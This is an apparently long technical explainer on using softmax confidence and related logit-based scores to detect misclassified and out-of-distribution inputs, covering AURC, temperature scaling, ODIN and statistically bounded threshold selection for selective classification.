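# Softmax confidence as a reliability check on neural network classifiers, compared with checks on internal features

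## What a reliability check on a classifier has to do

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one class from a fixed list. It also produces a probability for every class, and the highest probability is a natural measure of whether to trust the answer. A reliability check scores how trustworthy a single prediction is, usually so that a system can act on the high-scoring predictions and pass the rest to a person or a slower model. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, describes a cervical screening system that keeps the predictions with the highest top probability and defers the rest.

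A softmax confidence check uses only the network's output. Other checks use the values that the internal layers compute on the way to that output, which may contain warning signs that are missing from the final probabilities.

### From image to probability

The network in Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, has a typical build. It is a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters, and it sorts the small colour pictures of the CIFAR-10 benchmark into ten classes. An image enters as pixel values, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. These intermediate numbers are the network's features. The last set before the output, the penultimate features, consists of 512 numbers per image. A final linear layer takes ten different weighted sums of them, one per class, and the results are the logits: raw scores that can be negative and have no fixed scale. The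 softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and the sum runs over all classes. Exponentiating makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and its probability, here 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

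Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities also add up to one whatever the image shows, so softmax can't assign any probability to the image belonging to none of the classes.

Gogulapati's network classified 9,292 of 10,000 test images correctly. A reliability check on it would ideally give the other 708 the lowest scores.

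### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

Finding those 708 images is misclassification detection, which means telling wrong predictions from right ones. Here the inputs are of a familiar kind, and the correct answer for each image is among the classes the network can choose from. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to answer, that more training data does not always fix such errors. Two classes may overlap, so that the same measurements can go with either label, or the model may be too simple to represent the true boundary between classes.

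Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data, often of a class the network never learned. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driving system trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, which had no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, every available label is wrong. A more accurate model with the same classes would still mislabel the dog, so the system needs a fallback that does not require a better label.

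Calibration is a separate requirement that the stated probability match the observed accuracy. For example, when a calibrated classifier makes predictions with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A doctor who reads "80%" on a screen needs this property, and so does anyone who uses the figure to calculate costs.

Covariate shift, a change in how inputs look while the classes stay the same, affects more than one of these jobs. Examples are blur, a new camera, or a drawing in place of a photograph. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) includes scans from other hospitals and animal breeds that were missing from the training set. A shifted image still has a correct label, and the network may well predict it, so a check that flags every sign of shift will reject correct predictions along with wrong ones.

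The confusion has affected how researchers test their methods. Jaeger and colleagues describe several research communities that all claim to detect classifier failures but measure different things. Work on OOD detection usually scores a check against an "outlier" label, which records where an image came from, not whether the classifier got it right. In their example, a classifier separates apes from bears. An ape of an unfamiliar breed may well be classified correctly, and whether it counts as an outlier is subjective. An ordinary bear misclassified as an ape is an inlier, so the usual protocol gives a check a better score for accepting it. Ferreira and colleagues also want to judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. That seems the right measure when the purpose is to stop wrong outputs. On images of a truly new class, the outlier and error labels agree, since every prediction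 is wrong.

### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a classifier makes five predictions. Three are right, with maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two are wrong, with MSPs of 0.90 and 0.60. As estimates of the chance that each prediction is right, these MSPs are too high overall. The wrong predictions average 0.75, and the five MSPs add up to 4.14 expected right answers when only three are right.

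The same scores rank the predictions rather well. Pairing each right prediction with each wrong one gives six pairs, and the right prediction has the higher score in all but one, where it scores 0.70 against 0.90. The resulting fraction, five out of six or 0.83, is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random right prediction scores higher than a random wrong one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect order. In OOD detection, the AUROC is calculated the same way, by comparing familiar inputs with OOD ones.

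Scores can rank right predictions above wrong ones without being calibrated, and the reverse also holds. Subtracting 0.228 from each of the five scores makes them add up to exactly 3, the number of right predictions, but doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. If all five predictions get a score of 0.60 instead, the scores are perfectly calibrated on this small set, because 60% of the predictions are right, but they can't separate right predictions from wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.5.

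Jaeger and colleagues conclude that anyone who can set the cut-off on labelled validation data needs the scores only to rank cases. They can meet a rule such as "turn away 20% of cases" or "leave at most 5% errors" by moving the cut-off until the condition holds, whatever the absolute values of the scores.

Recalibrating a score usually does little to improve decisions about which predictions to accept or reject. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that applying one strictly increasing function to every score preserves their order, so the same predictions are accepted at any given acceptance rate. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all logits by one constant before the softmax. This can reorder predictions a little, because the effect on the top probability also depends on the other logits. Rabanser and Papernot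 tested it on three networks for CIFAR-100, a benchmark with a hundred classes. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, fell on all three networks, but the quality of the ordering hardly changed.

An ensemble of five independently trained networks improved the ranking most. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that better ranking requires richer information than a rescaled confidence, and they name learned scores on hidden features as one source. But the methods that improved the ranking in this comparison were the ensemble and a modified training scheme, so the experiment only indirectly supports reading a single network's features.

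Poor calibration and poor ranking can still occur together. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions. For conditions where calibration was worse among the patients who had the condition, rejecting low-confidence predictions also worked less well. This is a correlation across conditions and does not contradict the arithmetic above. One plausible mechanism is that a model that gives sick patients too low a probability of disease will be confidently wrong about them, which harms the ranking of its predictions as well as their calibration.

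### Coverage, selective risk and the area under their curve

A score becomes a decision once someone picks a threshold $\tau$ and accepts every prediction that scores at least $\tau$. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted. Selective risk is the error rate among them. For $N$ predictions with scores $s_i$, and with $e_i$ equal to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge \tau\}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge \tau\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge \tau\}}$$

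where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is so high that nothing passes, the risk is undefined, and it would be a mistake to report it as zero. The five predictions give these values as the threshold comes down:

| Threshold | Newly accepted prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 40% | 0% |
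| 0.90 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but it can also have the opposite effect. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 discards a correct prediction but keeps a wrong one, so the risk rises from 25% to 33%.

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and the area under it is the AURC, for which lower is better. In its simplest form, the AURC is the average of the last column, here 0.197. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as an estimate of the expected error rate when coverage is picked at random. A perfect ordering would accept all three right predictions before either wrong one, but would still have an AURC of 0.13, because accepting everything means accepting the two errors. The e-AURC is the excess over that value, here 0.067, and it comes entirely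 from the one pair in the wrong order.

The AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the ordering, while the AUROC depends on the ordering alone. The difference matters when a check changes the classifier itself. A method that makes the classifier less accurate can raise its AUROC if the added errors are easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues found a case where the two measures ranked methods differently. They compared ConfidNet, an add-on network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class, with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many passes through the network with random units switched off in each. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on both CIFAR benchmarks. But dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was better (lower) on both, at 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100 and very slightly lower on CIFAR-10. The AURC is the more useful measure for someone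 who wants fewer undetected errors.

AURC figures are safest to compare within a single study, because details of the calculation can shift the result. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* starts its curve at a coverage of one prediction and divides the area by the width of the remaining range. Jaeger and colleagues found one earlier program that ordered predictions with equal scores arbitrarily, and another that let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve.

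### From the reject option to the network's own layers

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer dates from the 1950s. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read characters degraded by poor printing and electronic noise. He assigned a loss to each outcome (error, rejection, correct recognition) and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss.

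The result, now known as Chow's rule, follows from comparing expected losses. Let an error have a loss of 1, a rejection a loss of $c$ and a correct answer a loss of 0. If $p$ is the true probability that the top class is correct, accepting the prediction has an expected loss of $1-p$ and rejecting it has a loss of $c$, so the system should accept when $p$ is greater than $1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability is on, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

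But $p$ is the true probability, and the MSP is only a network's estimate of it. For the five predictions, a threshold of 0.8 accepts the wrong one at 0.90 and rejects two others, at a total cost of 1.4. A threshold of 0.93 would reject three and accept no errors, at a total cost of 0.6. Five cases are far too few to set a threshold, but they illustrate why the scores need to be calibrated when the threshold is calculated from costs, though not when it is chosen on labelled data.

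Chow also assumed that the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise were known. His rule handles a smudge that could be either of two letters. The out-of-distribution (OOD) problem is how to handle inputs that his assumptions exclude, such as a symbol from outside the alphabet.

Later work applied Chow's trade-off in new settings. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) developed a general theory of selective classification, the modern name for predicting with an option to abstain, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the MSP as the baseline for both tasks. SelfChecker (2021) tests a network's final prediction against the evidence in its internal layers.

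The network's internal features contain at least as much information about an error as the MSP, because the MSP is computed from them. In Gogulapati's network, 512 features determine ten logits, which determine the MSP, and neither step adds information about the image. But a check on the features can easily produce a worse score than the MSP. The final layer learned its weighted sums from 45,000 labelled images, whereas a check on the features needs its own method of reducing 512 numbers to one score, often based on far fewer examples. Which check works better may also depend on the kind of failure, since a cat that looks like a dog may affect the features differently from an image that belongs to none of the classes.

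## Computing a confidence score from the softmax output

A confidence score reduces the logits for one input to a single number. It requires almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed the logits to make its prediction. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the simplest score, but other formulas use the same logits and can rank the same predictions differently.

### Scores from the probabilities

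Suppose a three-class network gives an image logits of 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Four common scores use only these probabilities:

| Score | Formula | Value here | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.844 | Estimated chance that the prediction is right |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.730 | Lead of the top class over the runner-up |
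| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | 0.52 | Spread of probability over all classes |
| Sum of squares | $\sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.727 | Concentration of probability on few classes |

Entropy is the only one of the four that falls as confidence rises. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ (1.10 for three classes) when $K$ classes share it equally. Reversing its sign gives a confidence score.

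With two classes, all four scores rank inputs in the same order, because the top probability determines the other one. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum softmax probability. The margin indicates higher confidence for the second set, where the top class has a clear lead, while entropy and the sum of squares indicate higher confidence for the first, where one class is ruled out.

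Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that, by Chow's rule, no other score could limit errors better than the MSP if the softmax probabilities were the true ones. The other formulas can help only because the probabilities are estimates.

The sum of squares is the basis of a method that Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, proposed for detecting wrong predictions. If the image's true label were a random draw from the softmax distribution, and the classifier guessed by making a second draw, the two would match with probability $g = \sum_k p_k^2$. DOCTOR rejects a prediction when

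$$\frac{1-g}{g} > \gamma$$

for a chosen threshold $\gamma$. In the example the ratio is 0.273/0.727, or 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept the prediction. The rule is the same as accepting when $g$ is at least $1/(1+\gamma)$.

Granese and colleagues justify the rule by proving that the true error probability lies between $1-\sqrt{g}$ and $1-g$, plus or minus a term that grows with the distance between the softmax probabilities and the true ones. For the example, the limits are 0.15 and 0.27. They are tight only when the softmax probabilities are nearly correct, and then one minus the MSP already gives the error probability, here 0.156.

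In experiments by Granese and colleagues, the sum of squares beat the MSP by at most 0.002 in AUROC on four image datasets and seemed to beat it by 0.007 to 0.023 on three sets of written reviews. They also tested a second version of DOCTOR that uses the MSP instead of the sum of squares, and it scored exactly as well on all three review sets. Its advantage can't come from the other probabilities, because it doesn't use them. Cattelan and Silva show that this version must rank predictions exactly as the MSP does, yet its reported AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.685, against 0.938 for the MSP. They suspect that Granese and colleagues used too few thresholds to calculate the AUROC. The same flaw probably explains the apparent gain on the reviews.

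### The first experiments on the MSP

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on images, text and speech. They trained a classifier for each task, split its test predictions into right and wrong, and measured how well the MSP separated the two groups. Their paper also introduced the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

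| Task | Network | Error rate | AUROC | Mean MSP on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Three-layer fully connected | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual network | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | Linear, on averaged word vectors | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | Linear, on word vectors | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
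| 6 Reuters news subjects | One-layer, on word counts | 2.5% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | One-layer, on word counts | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech, *Wall Street Journal* | Recurrent network (LSTM) | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | Two-layer, on word vectors | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The last two columns show why the MSP has both critics and users. A digit classifier whose wrong predictions have an average confidence of 86% badly misleads anyone who reads that figure as the probability of being correct. But its confidence is usually even higher on digits it classifies correctly, so the MSP works well for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be correct.

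A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also measured precision, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. Averaged over the possible thresholds, the MSP's precision on MNIST was about 48%, compared with 1.7% for random flagging. On average, then, about half of the digits flagged using the MSP had been classified correctly.

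They then mixed each familiar test set with inputs from elsewhere:

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters (Omniglot) | 0.96 | 0.86 |
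| MNIST | Printed letters (notMNIST) | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| IMDB | Product reviews | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise. The AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits scored higher. The printed letters were harder to detect than the noise, perhaps because they share more strokes with digits.

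The weakest result was for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire and tested on weblogs, where the AUROC was 0.61, only a little better than guessing. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs are unusually close to the training data, and that the test has to score each word separately. A noun in a weblog may look much like a noun in a newspaper, and the tagger still has the correct label for it, so this is closer to covariate shift than to an unknown class. A low AUROC here doesn't necessarily mean that the tagger made many undetected errors.

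The speech tests used a recurrent network that recognises phones, the basic sounds of speech. The MSP separated clean recordings from ones with added street, car or restaurant noise with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and from Chinese speech with an AUROC of 0.85. To get these results, the researchers left the logit for the "blank" symbol out of the softmax, because the network predicts this symbol with high confidence at most time steps.

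With a different speech network, the noise barely affected accuracy, raising the error rate from 29.7% on clean speech to 30.4% on distorted speech. Across the noises and the Chinese speech, the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) was only 0.80. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a decoder that reconstructs the input from the network's internal representation, and a small module that learned to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones. The module raised the average to 0.97. On MNIST, a similar module raised it from 0.93 to 1.00. The comparison somewhat favours the module, which had been trained on distorted examples, although of other types. A system that rejected all the noisy speech would also discard mostly correct predictions. Still, the result shows that the internal features contained information about the noise that the MSP lacked.

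### Scores from the logits

The maximum logit is the largest raw score, 4 in the example. The logit margin is the gap between the top two logits, here 2. The energy score combines all the logits:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The sum is the denominator of the softmax. Its logarithm, the log-sum-exp, is 4.17 here, so the energy is −4.17. A higher energy indicates that an input is more likely to be OOD, so the confidence score is the negative energy, which equals the log-sum-exp.

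Adding 10 to each of the logits 4, 2 and 1 gives 14, 12 and 11. The softmax probabilities, all scores computed from them, and the logit margin stay the same. The maximum logit rises to 14, and the energy falls to −14.17.

The MSP relates to these two scores by a short identity, which *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) derives:

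$$\log \text{MSP} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

In the example, 4 − 4.17 is −0.17, which is the logarithm of 0.844. The MSP depends only on the difference between the two quantities, so their overall size cancels out. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed the energy score for this purpose and argues that the lost size is useful. It compares a familiar image with a photograph of a house number from another dataset. Their MSPs are 1.0 and 0.99 respectively, and their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. The energies are much further apart, but the MSP also puts the two images in the right order, and the AUROC depends only on order. The identity shows what the two scores measure, but experiments are needed to determine whether either ranks images better.

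Cattelan and Silva give another reason to be cautious about measuring confidence by the size of the logits. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so training does not fix the average level of the logits. Adding 10 to all the logits for every input would not change how the inputs rank by confidence, but a shift that differs from input to input could change the ranking arbitrarily. In most of the classifiers they examined, the logits averaged close to zero, so the problem affects only a few networks.

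The maximum logit has an advantage when many of a network's classes are similar. If a fourth class is a near-duplicate of the top one and also gets a logit of 4, the MSP drops from 0.84 to 0.46 while the maximum logit stays at 4. The drop reflects doubt about which of the two classes is correct, even though the object is as familiar as before. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) reports that the maximum logit outperformed the MSP on image sets with hundreds of classes and at finding unexpected objects in street scenes. The maximum logit also works for networks that can assign several labels to one image, which have no softmax.

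The maximum logit and the log-sum-exp don't fall when a competing class's logit rises, which is a weakness in misclassification detection. If the logits change from (4, 2, 1) to (4, 3.9, 1), the top two classes become almost equally likely and the MSP falls to 0.51. The maximum logit doesn't change, and the log-sum-exp rises from 4.17 to 4.67, which indicates more confidence. In experiments by Granese and colleagues, the energy score was worse than the MSP at detecting wrong predictions on all four image datasets. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.787, against 0.869 for the MSP. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites work by Xia and Bouganis, which found that many methods that beat the MSP at OOD detection are worse at separating right from wrong predictions on familiar inputs.

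### Temperature and the order of inputs

With a temperature $T$, the constant that divides the logits in temperature scaling, the MSP becomes

$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-(z_{\max}-z_k)/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the maximum softmax probability is 0.63 at $T=2$ and 0.98 at $T=0.5$.

A common claim is that temperature cannot change the ranking. That is true of the classes within one input, so the prediction never changes. It is also true across inputs if there are only two classes, since the MSP then depends on a single gap between logits. With three or more classes the claim is false:

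| Logits | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2.5, −10) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| (3, 2, 2) | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The first input has one competing class close behind the top class, and the second has two that are further behind. At $T=1$ the two distant classes together have more probability than the close one. Lowering the temperature shrinks their share faster, and the confidence order of the inputs reverses at about $T=0.72$. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the confidence order of three images is different at each of three temperatures.

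At very low temperatures only the nearest competitor matters, so the MSP ranks inputs by their logit margin. At very high temperatures, the exponential is almost a straight line and the MSP is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean of the $K$ logits. The ranking then follows the gap between the top logit and the average one. Temperature thus moves the MSP between two different logit scores.

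How much temperature scaling changes the ranking of inputs by confidence depends on the network. Rabanser and Papernot found that it hardly changed the ranking for their three CIFAR-100 networks. They argue that it affects a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, because two inputs trade places only if their scores are equal at the chosen temperature. In fact, two inputs trade places if their scores cross anywhere between $T=1$ and the chosen temperature, and there may be many such pairs.

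Cattelan and Silva found large effects in some networks when they tested 84 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a photograph benchmark with a thousand classes. They used 5,000 labelled images to choose the temperature with the lowest AURC and 45,000 others to measure the result, and repeated this over ten random splits. Their measure is a rescaled AURC that is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one. The table gives it for the EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network with a notoriously poor MSP, and for the older and less accurate VGG16:

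| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Probability margin | 0.382 | 0.190 |
| Sum of squares | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Maximum normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

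For the EfficientNet, tuning the temperature for AURC removed more than half of the excess and raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86. For VGG16, none of the methods improved on the plain MSP. Of the 84 networks, 58 gained noticeably from at least one method. Tuning the temperature for calibration gave an average gain of 0.037, compared with 0.058 for tuning it for AURC, so a temperature chosen for calibration is usually not the best one for ranking.

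The best temperatures were generally below 1, which sharpens the probabilities. This helps because the many classes with almost no chance of being right can together add enough to the softmax denominator to lower the MSP, regardless of any real doubt about the prediction. In EfficientNet-B3, for example, the classes ranked hundredth and lower together contributed twice as much to the denominator as the runner-up did. Tuning the temperature cut their contribution to 0.005 times the runner-up's. The networks that improved most were underconfident, although Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to cause poor rankings. They suspect that the cause is training methods that deliberately soften the labels.

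Their own score, the maximum normalised logit, subtracts the mean from the logits and divides the largest result by the overall size of the vector:

$$\frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

For logits of 4, 2 and 1 and $p=5$, this gives 0.945. Subtracting the mean puts most of the unlikely classes near zero, and a large $p$ makes their contribution negligible. Only the exponent $p$ needs tuning, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune it on ImageNet. The new score had the highest average gain of all the scores, 0.069, but that average assumes the user checks the result and keeps the MSP for networks such as VGG16, where the new score is worse.

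Raising the temperature can worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) applied a temperature of about 15 to ten predictive-coding networks, which adjust their internal activity until neighbouring layers agree. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions fell from 0.841 to 0.789. Most of the drop came between $T=1$ and $T=10$. The curve then levelled off, as expected when the ranking approaches its high-temperature limit.

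### ODIN

High temperatures have been more useful for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. ODIN, the method introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), combines a high temperature with a small change to the image.

The first step is to compute the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at a high temperature, typically 1,000. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the MSP is then 0.3339, barely above one third. The score is no longer meaningful as a probability, but small differences in score between inputs can still be used to rank them.

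The second step changes the image slightly in the direction that raises this score. The method computes the gradient of the log score with respect to every pixel value, which indicates whether increasing that value would raise or lower the score. It then moves each value by a fixed small amount $\varepsilon$ in the favourable direction:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log \text{MSP}_T(x)\right)$$

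The final score is the maximum softmax probability for the altered image, computed at the same temperature. The alteration tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for out-of-distribution images, which widens the gap between their scores. The method needs no retraining, but it needs access to the network's gradients and a second pass through the network.

Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of OOD images that also passed. They tested a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, using cropped TinyImageNet pictures as the OOD inputs. The share fell from 34.7% with the plain MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. The gains varied a great deal. For the same type of network trained on CIFAR-100, with shrunken TinyImageNet pictures, the share fell from 82.2% to 44.3%.

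These figures depend on some knowledge of the OOD inputs. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and used them to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but someone who deploys a classifier often can't know in advance what unfamiliar inputs it will receive. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) argues against requiring OOD examples and chooses $\varepsilon$ without them.

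The settings that suit OOD detection do not carry over to misclassification detection. Granese and colleagues found that ODIN detected misclassifications best with a temperature of 1.3 and no change to the image. In their test on CIFAR-10, where one in five of the inputs to be rejected was OOD, the AUROC was 0.896 with the original settings and 0.946 with the new ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether changing the image helps for this purpose. Changing it raised the AUROC of the sum of squares from 0.940 to 0.952 on CIFAR-10, but this gain may be exaggerated because Granese and colleagues had no separate validation data and chose $\varepsilon$ by its average results on the datasets they reported. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) tested the same step with its own softmax-based score and found that leaving the image unchanged was close to optimal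 in most cases.

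## Turning the score into a decision to accept or reject

Choosing a threshold with a known error rate requires labelled data, and many mistakes in choosing it involve using the same data twice.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the classifier and the formula for the score. Retraining or a new temperature produces different scores, and the old threshold no longer applies to them.
2. Set aside labelled examples for choosing the threshold, and use them for nothing else. The usual name for them is the calibration set, although choosing a threshold does not require calibrated probabilities. They should come from the same source as the inputs the system will receive.
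3. Run the classifier on these examples, and record each prediction's score and whether it was right.
4. Sort the predictions by score and draw the risk-coverage curve.
5. Choose a threshold.
6. Apply it once to fresh labelled data, and report the coverage and selective risk there.

Gogulapati followed this order with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using 45,000 to train the network, 2,000 to choose which version of it to keep, 2,000 to build other reliability scores and list candidate thresholds, and the last 1,000 to choose among those thresholds. The 10,000 official test images were used only for the final measurement.

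### Three ways to choose the threshold

The simplest rule is a fixed probability threshold, such as accepting every prediction with an MSP of at least 0.9. The rule needs no labelled data, but without labels its error rate is unknown. If the probabilities were calibrated, at most 10% of the accepted predictions would be wrong. That share can be higher if the network is overconfident, while if it is underconfident, the rule rejects many predictions that the system could have used.

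Rejecting a fixed share of inputs suits an organisation with limited staff. If a laboratory can review one case in ten, it sets the threshold at the score that one in ten recent inputs falls below. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) formalises this goal as minimising the error rate among accepted predictions while keeping coverage above a set level. On Gogulapati's test images, rejecting the 1,000 with the lowest MSP removed 425 of the 708 errors. The other 283 remained among 9,000 accepted predictions, an error rate of 3.1%. The rule fixes only the workload, so if the inputs became harder, the staff would still review one case in ten and more errors would go unreviewed.

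Users can also set the error rate they will tolerate among accepted predictions, then accept as many predictions as the labelled data can justify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer this to assigning costs as Chow did, because costs, such as that of an autopilot handing control back to the driver, are often hard to specify. However, the data then determine the share of predictions accepted, which may leave more rejected cases than anyone can review. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that established methods of this kind certify the error rate for one target but not the share accepted.

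### A bound on the error rate

The error rate observed on a few hundred examples can be well below the true one. A rule with a true error rate of 3% will make two errors or fewer in 200 accepted predictions about 6% of the time, and will then appear to have a rate of 1% or less. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the true error rate at which such a lucky result would have only a small chance $\delta$. For $k$ errors in $m$ accepted predictions, it is the value of $b$ that solves

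$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of $k$ errors or fewer when the true rate is $b$. Statistical software gives the answer directly, as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $m-k$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the result is a one-sided 95% bound:

| Errors | Accepted | Observed rate | Bound for one threshold | Bound when testing ten thresholds |
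|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8,000 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 800 | 1% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 1% | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

A user with a 2% limit on the error rate could use the rule with 8 errors in 800 accepted examples but not the one with 2 errors in 200, although both have an observed error rate of 1%. Even a rule with no errors needs 299 accepted examples before the upper bound on its error rate falls below 1%.

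Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), uses this bound to search for a threshold. It sorts the $m$ labelled examples by score and tries the middle score as the threshold. If the bound for the accepted examples is below the target, the search moves to a lower threshold, which accepts more examples, and otherwise it moves to a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, or about ten for 1,000 examples. SGR divides $\delta$ by the number of steps, which produces the last column of the table. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies SGR to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

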